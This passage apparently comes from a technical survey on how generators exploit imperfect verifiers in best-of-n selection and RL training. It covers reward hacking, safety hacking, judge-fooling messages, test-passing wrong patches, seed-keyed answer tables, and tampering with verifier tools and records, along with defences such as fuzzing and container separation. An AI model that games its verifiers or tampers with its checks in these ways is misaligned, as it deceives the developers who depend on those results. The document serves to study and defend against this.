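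Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences were not clearer because best-of-n was already close to optimal. Their theory shows that this is the case when an answer is simply right or wrong and n is well chosen. They expect a larger advantage when quality is a matter of degree, such as when the reasoning in a proof matters as well as its final answer, but they have not tested this.

### Softened selection with a tuned strength

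Khalaf and colleagues study a simpler method called Soft Best-of-n. It releases candidate i with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score of i). At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Suppose a generator produces four answers equally often and the system draws many candidates:

| Score of the answer | Best-of-n | Softened, λ = 5 | Pessimistic, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
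| 0.9 | 100% | 56% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 34% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The softened method always leaves some chance of a poor answer, while the pessimistic one drops answers that score below a cut-off.

The difficulty is choosing the strength. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as n increases, so a search for the best setting can't stop at a peak lower than the best one. Their tuning procedure, HedgeTune, uses a sample of candidates that have both a verifier score and a true score, such as a rating from a stronger and more expensive model. It converts the verifier's scores to percentiles and finds the setting at which a small increase in strength no longer changes average true quality. For the softened method, the true score and the verifier's percentile are uncorrelated among the selected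 answers at that setting.

The tuning happens once, and selection then takes the same compute as best-of-n. Converting scores to percentiles is probably important. With raw scores, the candidate that scores 15 in the noise example would win almost every time, even after considerable softening, but its percentile is only slightly higher than the next candidate's.

A synthetic test used 60,000 generated answers to one prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality among the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, softened selection gave roughly 10% more true quality than best-of-n. Another experiment used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on labels from a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped. Where true quality under best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, tuned softened selection reached the peak and avoided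 the decline. Where the reward model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection.

If softened selection only matches the peak quality of best-of-n, then best-of-n with a smaller n achieves the same quality with less compute. Softening is then useful mainly when n is fixed for another reason or when one batch must serve several purposes.

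### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Softening treats all high scores alike, including deserved ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the score of each candidate according to how unusual it looks. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the generator. The network does this well for answers similar to those it has seen and badly for others, so its error measures unfamiliarity. The system then selects by

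adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error

Training the network requires prompts but no labels. In addition to the forward pass that scores it, each candidate needs one pass through the small network and one through the lower layers of the reward model. Yu and colleagues estimate that this extra computation is of the same order as scoring the candidate, and note that the passes can run in parallel.

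The test used Llama-3.2-3B as the generator and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K training problems. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of candidates, then the accuracy at 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
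| Score with penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy on all three sets and greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. But on the two harder sets it worked better without the reward model, whose scores were evidently lowering accuracy. A developer with such a verifier would gain more from replacing it than from correcting its scores.

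Part of the penalty's benefit may come from favoring answers in the right format. In one example, a long, incorrect answer without the required final line had one of the highest scores among 1,000 candidates, but fell to 996th place after the penalty. A short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place to first. An exact check for the final line would have rejected the first answer with almost no computation. Comparing the penalty with such a filter would show how much more the penalty adds. The penalty could also discard an unusual answer that is better than the familiar ones.

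The network needs to reproduce the representations accurately, but only up to a point. Larger versions were more accurate but made selection slightly worse, presumably because they also reproduced the representations of unusual answers well. When the network instead learned to imitate a random network, as in an older method for detecting novelty, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%.

### Ensembles and a cap on n

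An *ensemble* scores each candidate with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. Scoring with k models takes k times as much computation. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues that Yu and colleagues cite, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it because, as with stacked gates, the models share some errors. Suppose two verifiers each badly overrate 1% of candidates, and the ensemble takes the lower score. If their errors are independent, both overrate only one candidate in 10,000. If they share half of their errors, both overrate about one in 200, and best-of-n with a few hundred candidates will probably select one of these.

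Capping n is the only one of these remedies that saves compute. It requires labelled candidates, but a developer can test every batch size with one set of them. Suppose there are N labelled candidates for a task, sorted from the lowest score to the highest. Of all possible batches of n, the candidate in position k wins a share of

(number of ways to choose n − 1 from k − 1)/(number of ways to choose n from N)

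Adding up these shares for the correct candidates gives the success rate at n. For example, with four candidates and batches of two, the shares are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used this kind of estimator, which is much less noisy than drawing batches at random. It can't estimate the success rate for batches larger than N, so the pilot has to be at least as large as the batches planned for release.

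One cap can't suit every task. In Huang and colleagues' bound, the best n rises with C and falls with ε, so the best batch is larger when correct answers are rare and smaller when the verifier is less accurate. Both C and ε vary from prompt to prompt, and Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know in advance at what n results start to decline. A cap chosen on average results will still be too high for some prompts, and it limits coverage on hard ones.

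### Selecting under a learned safety constraint

Many systems discard candidates that a safety classifier rejects, then release the remaining one that a reward model scores highest. Wachi and colleagues define *safety hacking* as releasing an unsafe answer that passed the classifier. Whether generating more candidates makes the result less safe depends on which group has the higher top scores, the safe answers or the unsafe ones that passed.

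Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation. Of all candidates, 39% are safe and pass the classifier, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the classifier correctly rejects the other 60%. The unsafe answers that pass have a lower true reward than the safe ones, but the reward model's errors on them are five times as large. The share of released answers that are unsafe rises from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Picking at random from the answers that pass keeps the share near its original level, so the ranking causes the increase. Wachi and colleagues also prove that this can happen however small the average errors of the classifier and the reward model are. If a share ε of outputs are unsafe, pass the classifier and outscore every safe answer, a few times 1/ε candidates are enough to make an unsafe release likely.

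The effect was smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and ranked them with one of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork. A separate model, the HarmBench classifier, judged which released answers were unsafe.

| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe with 1 candidate | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unsafe with 256 candidates | 13.4% | 6.8% |
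| – no safe answer had passed the filter | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| – an unsafe answer outscored every safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

Both columns used the same candidates and filter, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. With Skywork, more candidates made the released answers safer. This may not continue beyond 256 candidates, because the result would then depend on scores too rare to appear in a batch of that size. The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes, so the rates are approximate.

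Wachi and colleagues also applied pessimistic selection to the answers that passed the filter. With Beaver, this kept the unsafe share closer to that of a random pick. With Skywork, it released unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than best-of-n, because it gave less weight to Skywork's ranking, which favoured safe answers.

Its advantage is a limit that doesn't depend on n. If a share κ of the answers that pass are unsafe, the unsafe share among released answers differs from κ by at most √(D × κ(1 − κ)), where D measures how far selection moves away from a random pick. With κ = 1% and D = 4, the unsafe share could still reach 21%, so the limit offers little protection unless selection is very close to random or the filter is very accurate. Neither the filter's error rate on single answers nor the reward model's average accuracy predicts the unsafe share among released answers. An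 operator can measure that share by running the whole pipeline at the planned n and having people label the released answers.

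## When the generator learns to satisfy the verifier

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's verdicts as a reward to train the generator, so a type of wrong answer that the verifier accepts once in a thousand answers can become the generator's usual way of answering. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, where the reward rises while performance on the intended task stalls or falls. Best-of-n can also release a wrong answer that the verifier overrates, but this doesn't make the generator more likely to repeat it, because the generator isn't changed.

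### From one false accept to a habit

Many developers train with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The generator writes a group of answers to each task, and the verifier gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group)/standard deviation of the rewards in the group

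Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the generator writes eight answers to a hard problem. Seven are real attempts that fail, and the eighth contains no solution but happens to pass the verifier. The eighth answer's advantage is about 2.5. On an easy problem where seven of eight answers pass, each accepted answer has an advantage of only 0.35. A false accept therefore influences training most when it occurs on a task the generator rarely solves.

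After this update, the generator writes such answers slightly more often, so the verifier rewards more of them. Once nearly every answer uses the same trick, all the rewards in a group are equal and every advantage is zero. Training then has no signal that could move the generator away from the trick.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when this loop grows, for a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The reward depends only on p, so p and q can rise together. The logarithm of q/(1 − q) grows at the rate

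p(1 − p) × [(e − c)·(c − r) + q × |e − c|²]

Here c, e and r are the directions in which changing the model's parameters most increases the probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, respectively. The second term in the brackets is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors make further accepted errors more likely. The first term is positive if learning to write correct answers instead of rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. If it is negative and large enough in magnitude, the accepted errors disappear.

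In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness fell from the start when half of the accepted answers were initially wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and kept rising when 10% were. They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, and the model had seen copied hints in earlier fine-tuning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's test answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

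### Why the average error rate predicts little

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and added known errors to an exact verifier. With no errors added, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

| Error added to the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower, usually with similar final accuracy |
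| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the correct number | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

The last two errors differ only in the word that triggers them. When the trigger was the polite word, the generator added it and otherwise reasoned much as before, but when it was the name of the programming language, the generator began to write imitation programs and invent their output. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the generator initially writes the trigger and to the quality of the answers that contain it. If the trigger is common and those answers are worse than average, rewarding it destroys the skill.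 If they are better than average, accuracy stalls instead. A rare trigger that appears in bad answers tends to disappear.

Training can go worse with a verifier that has a lower initial error rate. When the verifier accepted near misses only above the correct number, or only below it, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than when it accepted them in both directions. But training went worse, probably because the generator learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

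False rejections did much less damage. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. One model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. If a verifier rejected every answer in a subject, a model would not be able to avoid rejection by changing how it wrote its answers.

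These were small models with artificial errors, but Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies that whether the generator can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often it occurs.

### The Gaia2 judge

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report an unplanned case. Gaia2 is a Meta benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks on a simulated phone. Its verifier compares every state-changing action with a reference solution. Fixed rules check exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model judges free text, such as the content of a message.

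When Froger and colleagues used this verifier as a training reward, an agent learned to fill its final message with increasingly complex code. These messages told the user nothing, but they overwhelmed the judge and it accepted them. This happened on search tasks, where sending the answer is the only action the verifier checks, so the verdict depended heavily on the judge's reading of one message. They then added a task-independent check on writing style, which stopped the hacking in later experiments. They do not report how often the trick worked or how many good messages the new check rejects.

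The team tests the verifier by altering reference solutions. Some changes keep a solution valid and others break it, so the team knows the correct verdict in advance. For example, a reworded message should pass, while a reply to the wrong email should fail. These tests are quick to run, but they cover only mistakes that someone has thought of, and the altered solutions may not resemble what agents do.

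The team therefore also labelled 450 agent runs by hand. Of the runs the verifier accepted, 99% were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt. Even this second test would probably not reveal a trick that agents discover only by training against the verifier.

### Predicting which weakness the generator finds

A generator can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries it and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions into a trick's *exposure*:

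exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one of seven language models as judge. They studied 14 kinds of non-answer, such as stray symbols, random characters and unsupported claims of correctness. The generator produced these on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so they planted each kind in the fine-tuning data at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, and rotated the amounts between runs.

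In 12 of the 36 main runs, the generator learned to exploit the judge. In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the trick the judge accepted most often in only 6 of them, and the one the generator used most often in only 2. In 6 other runs with just two planted tricks, exposure correctly predicted which trick would take hold first and roughly when.

A judge's overall accuracy was a misleading guide to whether the generator would exploit it. On hard problems, the generator exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. Another judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rejected nearly all of the 14 kinds of trick but accepted one kind on 84.7% of problems. Its average acceptance rate across all 14 kinds was only about 6%, which hides this weakness.

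In the main runs, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 spread. This threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with judges that weren't used to set it. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where an accepted trick had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy ones. On easy problems, tricks with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

However, exposure predicts only the first trick. In several runs, the generator later switched to one that the judge accepted more often. The method also covers only tricks that someone has listed, and a larger generator may invent others, as the Gaia2 agent did.

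### Verifiers that score too generously

A verifier can also be exploited if it rewards something that is easy to overdo. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each decision depends on up to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features determined a decision.

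A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain decisions by citing the relevant features. The researchers trained it against seven kinds of faulty verifier. The exact program also scored every answer but supplied no reward. The true score started at 0.73. Paired numbers in the table come from two runs.

| What the verifier does | True score after training | Verifier's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores exactly | 0.84, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.89 |
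| Asks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.67, 0.64 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Asks only whether the relevant features are among those cited | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.35 |
| Uses a set of rules with one rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.46 |
| Has a language model identify the cited features | 0.87 | 1.00 |

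The verifiers in the second and third rows are *optimistic*: on average, they score answers above their true quality. Neither penalises citing unnecessary features, so the generator learned to cite about eight features when three determined the decision. The verifier that checked only the decision accepted almost every answer right away, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect.

The missing rule did little harm because the verifier still ranked most explanations correctly, and training depends on how explanations rank within a group. The same was true of the language model. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. When the same amount of this misranking reached the generator, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones.

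By the end, random errors had lowered the true score about as much as the optimistic verifiers did. But the score from the randomly wrong verifier was too low, which would alert a developer, while the scores from the optimistic verifiers were nearly perfect. In ten repeat runs with different software and settings, the verifier in the second row lowered the true score every time, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22. The researchers could not explain the difference.

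### When noisy verdicts are good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks and reversed some of the verdicts. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results in a group with probability p, making a new random choice each time the task came up. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage, so the average signal is (1 − 2p) times the original. With p = 20%, the signal is 60% as strong and still points in the right direction.

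With correct verdicts, the final score was 89.0%. It stayed within one point of that with up to 20% noise and within about two points at 30%, though given the margins of error, the losses could be larger. At 40% noise, the score dropped substantially. Reversing the verdicts on individual answers instead of whole groups did more harm, lowering the score by about two points at 10% noise, because it can change the ranking within a group.

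Gupta and Joshi describe the signal as proportional to t − f, the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate, whenever errors are independent. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones would thus leave half the signal. The theory predicts slower learning if t − f is positive and collapse if it is negative.

These results cover errors that the generator cannot predict, but Plesner and colleagues say they do not cover persistent blind spots. Their tests with language models as judges show why this matters. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards rose. The lower score was still better than the untrained model's 48.7%. There was only one run with each judge.

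Tolerance for noisy rewards also varies between models. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, Qwen2.5-7B lost about four points on MATH-500 when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Entirely random rewards improved one Qwen model by 21 points, possibly because it had already seen the test problems. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, so the literature may overstate how much noise other models tolerate.

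### Screening and choosing a judge

Developers can look for exploitable errors before training. To estimate exposure, Lyu and colleagues ran each judge on a list of known tricks and sampled 4,000 answers from the generator, about 5% of the number it writes in one training run. For rule-based verifiers, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes feeding the same altered outputs to the verifier and a stricter version, then examining the cases where their verdicts differ. This can reveal simple faults, such as accepting the first number in an answer, but somebody has to write the stricter version.

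*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that language-model judges were more accurate than fixed rules in static tests but easier to exploit in training. It recommends fixed rules where they work well, and otherwise a combination of rules and a model. According to Gupta and Joshi, such a combination raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by 26%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* also found that verifiers that give only a verdict were much harder to exploit than those that write out their reasoning. In Lyu and colleagues' study, one verdict-only verifier with just 0.5 billion parameters accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of problems.

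A stronger judge reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained generators on lists of criteria and used a panel of other models as the reference. With a strong judge, the panel rejected 15–21% of the medical criteria and 19–28% of the science criteria that the generator had newly learned to satisfy. With a weak judge, the medical figure grew from 39% to 65% during training. The criteria can also be incomplete, which a better judge doesn't correct.

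### Rejecting or abstaining when unsure

Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers to prefer a verifier that scores too low over one that scores too high, if they must choose. The generator learns less when the verifier scores too low. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, correcting a rule-based checker's wrongful rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. A strict verifier may also reject nearly everything at first, leaving the generator little to learn from. *Abstain-R1* (2026) therefore trained its model on good examples before using a strict verifier as the reward.

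A judge can also abstain, and the system can then leave the answer out of the group so that it earns neither reward nor penalty. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested abstention as a third verdict outside training, with a model that reviewed an agent's steps before the agent carried them out. On one set of tasks, the reviewer abstained on 17.5% to 29% of sound steps when it reviewed at least two steps at a time. On another, it became much worse at separating good steps from bad ones as it reviewed more steps at a time, even among the cases it decided. A judge that abstains mostly on hard tasks would also leave the generator little to learn from those tasks.

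### Limiting what the judge reads

Flattering or confusing text elsewhere in the output cannot affect a judge that receives only the final answer. Lyu and colleagues' judges normally received only the marked final answer, but if there was none, they received the last 1,000 characters of the output. The planted tricks contained no marked answer, so they reached the judges through this fallback.

A rule that rejects unmarked answers would have blocked these tricks, although the generator might have learned to put a trick inside the marks. The rule would also reject some correct answers. In a hand check of 200 answers, the exact checker made five errors, all of them rejections of correct answers that lacked the mark. Hiding the reasoning also prevents the judge from noticing when a faulty method led to a right answer.

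### Retraining on discovered failures

Developers can also train the judge to reject tricks the generator has found. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, this cut the average number of false accepts during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. However, a new search still found tricks that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The result also comes from a single pair of generator and judge.

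Blocking one trick can also shift the generator to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a fixed rule that blocked one trick. In two of them, the rule blocked the trick that had originally taken hold first, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 training steps. Developers therefore have to repeat the search after each repair, which requires more training runs.

### A verifier that never supplies reward

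Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot show any monitor which accepted answers are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so the record is the same whether an accepted answer is correct or not. A longer record doesn't help. Detecting these errors requires a separate check, such as a person, an exact program or a different judge.

This second verifier can score a sample of answers without affecting the reward. Lyu and colleagues scored 200 answers this way every ten training steps, during which the generator wrote 2,560. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong, checking 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, provided the second verifier detects it. It might not if it tends to miss the same errors as the training judge. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a generator trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that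 also fooled the separate judge used for evaluation.

Using the better verifier for training as well may not remove the exploit. When Egashira and colleagues used an exact verifier for one step in ten, training recovered from most stalls. They had to use it for every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the generator usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

Moya and colleagues used labels from an auditor to train the generator to avoid errors the verifier had accepted. On the digit task, this raised correctness from 2.2% to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of the accepted answers. But once audit labels influence training, the generator can learn to exploit the auditor's errors too, so the developer needs a separate set of checks to measure the result.

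## Protecting tests and the machines that run them

Flattering or confusing text has no effect on a test suite, but a verifier based on tests can still accept a wrong program in two ways. The tests may be incomplete, so the program passes without any attempt to cheat. The program also runs near the verifier, so it may alter what the verifier reads or reports. Adding tests reduces errors of the first kind, but it doesn't stop a program that replaces the testing tool.

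### How often wrong programs pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. A patch counted as a success if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, in line with the earlier finding that false accepts rise with the generator's strength. Such patches aren't always wrong, because a bug report can leave some behaviour unspecified. But on 21.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patches differed on an input that the bug report describes.

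Wrong patches also pass when nobody is trying to cheat. Rajan examined 873 passing patches from an open coding agent's training data, and a language model judged 6.9% of them wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found a much higher share in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from GitHub. Of a 9-billion-parameter model's distinct passing patches, 26% were wrong and another 37% remained undecided. The two studies used different generators, tasks and definitions of a wrong patch.

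### What incomplete tests do to training

An incomplete test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error doesn't average out during training as random noise does. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the damage in a preregistered comparison, with the questions and criteria fixed before data collection. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks from MBPP. One version of the training rewarded programs that passed the original tests, which average 3.1 per task. The other used a separate suite averaging 105.4 tests per task. Zhang ran each version five times and kept everything else the same.

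After 400 training steps, the two versions did almost equally well on 292 new tasks. The version trained on the larger suite scored 0.2 percentage points higher (90% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.7). Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 1.5 points. Yet the reward during training was 8.4 points higher with the original tests, so they made the model look better than it was. About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the larger suite. When Zhang inspected these failures, about half of the programs were wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

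The share of false accepts stayed flat throughout training, whereas tricks came to dominate in the experiments with language models as judges. When correct and wrong programs pass in the same group, both get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the wrong ones. Training pushes the generator towards errors only in groups where every passing program is wrong, and these made up about 12% of the groups with any passing program. The untrained model already made the same mistakes. A trick could still spread if it passed more often than genuine attempts to solve the problem.

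Zhang's results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short tasks, but the SWE-Gym study by Zhang and colleagues found similar results for a 9-billion-parameter model and whole code repositories. When they added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches, the trained model's scores on new tasks did not change detectably.

Removing or repairing tasks whose tests reject correct fixes helped more than adding tests, raising scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. The comparison is uneven, because the added tests left three quarters of the wrong patches undetected. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests the researchers judged, 55% had tests that reject correct fixes. The gain from fixing these tasks seems to conflict with Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, in which false rejections mostly slowed training. In those experiments, the generator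 could learn the form of answer that the verifier accepted, whereas a hidden test that requires an unstated function name rewards a lucky guess, which teaches the generator little.

Dropping the tasks that the generator never solves, a common shortcut, brought no such gain. In the original training set, 74% of these tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes, but these tasks had almost no effect on training because every attempt got the same reward of zero. The faulty tasks that do affect training are among those the generator sometimes solves, 20% of which had such a test.

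The small effect on training doesn't carry over to selection. If 15% of accepted programs fail a better test suite and half of those are really wrong, a system that picks an accepted program at random will release a wrong one about 7% of the time, however many candidates it generates.

### Adding tests and varying the inputs

A quick audit can show which tasks need better tests. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and looked for false accepts, which are programs that pass the original tests but fail the larger suite. On tasks where the audit found any, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. About half of all false accepts came from 18 of the 250 tasks.

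Language models can write the missing tests, but Rajan found that 61.9% of those tests failed on the reference fix. Asking another model whether a test blocks a wrong patch is also unreliable. Even after Rajan had discarded the tests that failed on the reference, the model was wrong in 38% of the cases that running the test could settle. A developer should therefore run every new test on both the reference and the wrong patch, and keep it only if the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. With this rule, Rajan obtained a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches. A test can still depend on a detail that only the reference happens to have, so Zhang and colleagues also required every patch not labelled wrong to pass it.

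The larger MBPP suite has 34 times as many tests as the original, although the verifier can stop at the first failure. Orlanski and colleagues found that the full CodeContests suite took about 40 times as long to run as ten tests, partly because it had a longer time limit. Adding tests matters less when preparing the test environment takes most of the time. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured about 90 seconds of preparation per attempt in *SWE-MiniSandbox* and about 15 seconds to compute the reward, which includes running the tests. Doubling the number of tests would therefore add at most about 14% to the combined time.

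A program can also exploit fixed inputs by storing the answers to them. Rajan found a patch that recognised the starting value of the tests' random number generator and returned answers from a table. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU task in which a program computed a correct result once and reused it, because every timed run had the same input. The repaired verifier gives each run a new input. These inputs take up about 8 gigabytes each, so it creates and deletes them one set at a time. Random inputs require a trusted way to work out the right answer, such as a reference program. The verifier should choose the random starting value after the candidate is final, and record that value so that the operator can repeat the check.

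### Fuzzing the verifier before training

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program many altered inputs to expose its faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* compares a verifier with a stricter version and fuzzes both with known kinds of wrong answers, such as contradictory results or programs that print the expected text without computing it.

The paper also measures what each repair contributes. A deliberately faulty checker for mathematics accepted 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, checking for contradictions changed nothing, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero. For code, the false-accept rate fell from 55% to 26% when the checker stopped treating printed text as a result, and to zero with hidden tests. Both zeros apply only to the generated cases, which came from a list of faults the author already had in mind.

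The experiments ran locally without a graphics processor, so fuzzing adds little to the cost of a training run. It can also find gaps in established tools. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers by the paper's stricter standard. A checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of them and all 40 correct answers, but it failed to parse 24% of the answers, compared with 10% for math-verify. With a wider range of formats, that strictness could make it reject correct answers.

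### Candidates that interfere with the verifier

More thorough tests help only if the verifier runs them as written. Zeng and colleagues audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which an AI agent works through a command line. They told three models to find a way to pass without doing the work, and did not show them the verifier's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). On Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89. A language model decided which passes were cheating, and a manual check of 49 tasks found no mistakes.

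The methods fall into a few classes: reading answers left in the environment, replacing tools that the verifier relies on, faking the records it inspects, and fitting the output to known checks. Many tasks allowed several of these methods. An earlier version of the audit, in Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found 323 of 1,968 tasks vulnerable. Both versions report 3,632 successful attacks, so the totals for vulnerable tasks probably differ because the researchers counted tasks differently.

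These figures show what is possible when a model is told to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead gave 13 models ordinary instructions and recorded how often they took a forbidden shortcut. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the tasks, every model took shortcuts, including those that had taken none before. The models tested are no longer current.

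### Separating the verifier

The first defence is to run the verifier on a machine that the candidate has never touched. Zeng and colleagues set this up automatically, using containers, which are isolated environments with their own files:

1. Run the reference solution in a temporary container and list the files it creates or changes.
2. Add any files that the tests refer to, and remove temporary ones. The result is the *output specification*, the list of files that may reach the verifier.
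3. Let the candidate do its work in its own container.
4. Start a fresh container from an untouched copy of the environment, and add the verifier's code.
5. Copy only the listed files into it and run the verifier there.
6. Have a model attempt the task, with access to the reference solution, to check that it is still solvable.

A replaced system tool or a background process in the candidate's container can no longer affect the verdict. But the first output specification is broad and usually includes the whole working directory. If that directory contains tests or software that the verifier loads, the candidate's altered copies are transferred too.

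### Automated search, repair and validation

Zeng and colleagues then search for remaining weaknesses in up to 15 rounds. In each round, one model gets up to three attempts to cheat. It can read the verifier's code, which compensates for its being weaker than the models that may attack later. If it succeeds, a second model proposes a repair to the verifier, the candidate's environment or the output specification.

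A repair takes effect only after it passes three checks. A reviewer looks for changes that weaken the tests or alter the task. All stored honest solutions must still pass. Finally, a model that sees neither the reference solution nor the verifier's code must solve the task from scratch. In one case, a repair passed all 11 stored solutions but left out a file that a new honest solution needed, and only the fresh attempt revealed this. In some of their experiments, Zhong and colleagues checked repairs against only a reference solution, and one repair blocked a legitimate way of loading code that the reference didn't use.

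The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, which is stronger than the models that did the hardening. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded in the original environment, after separation, and after the full procedure.

| Type of attempt | Terminal Bench | KernelBench (GPU programs) | SETA (generated command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93% → 94% → 91% | 99% → 100% → 98% | 95% → 96% → 90% |
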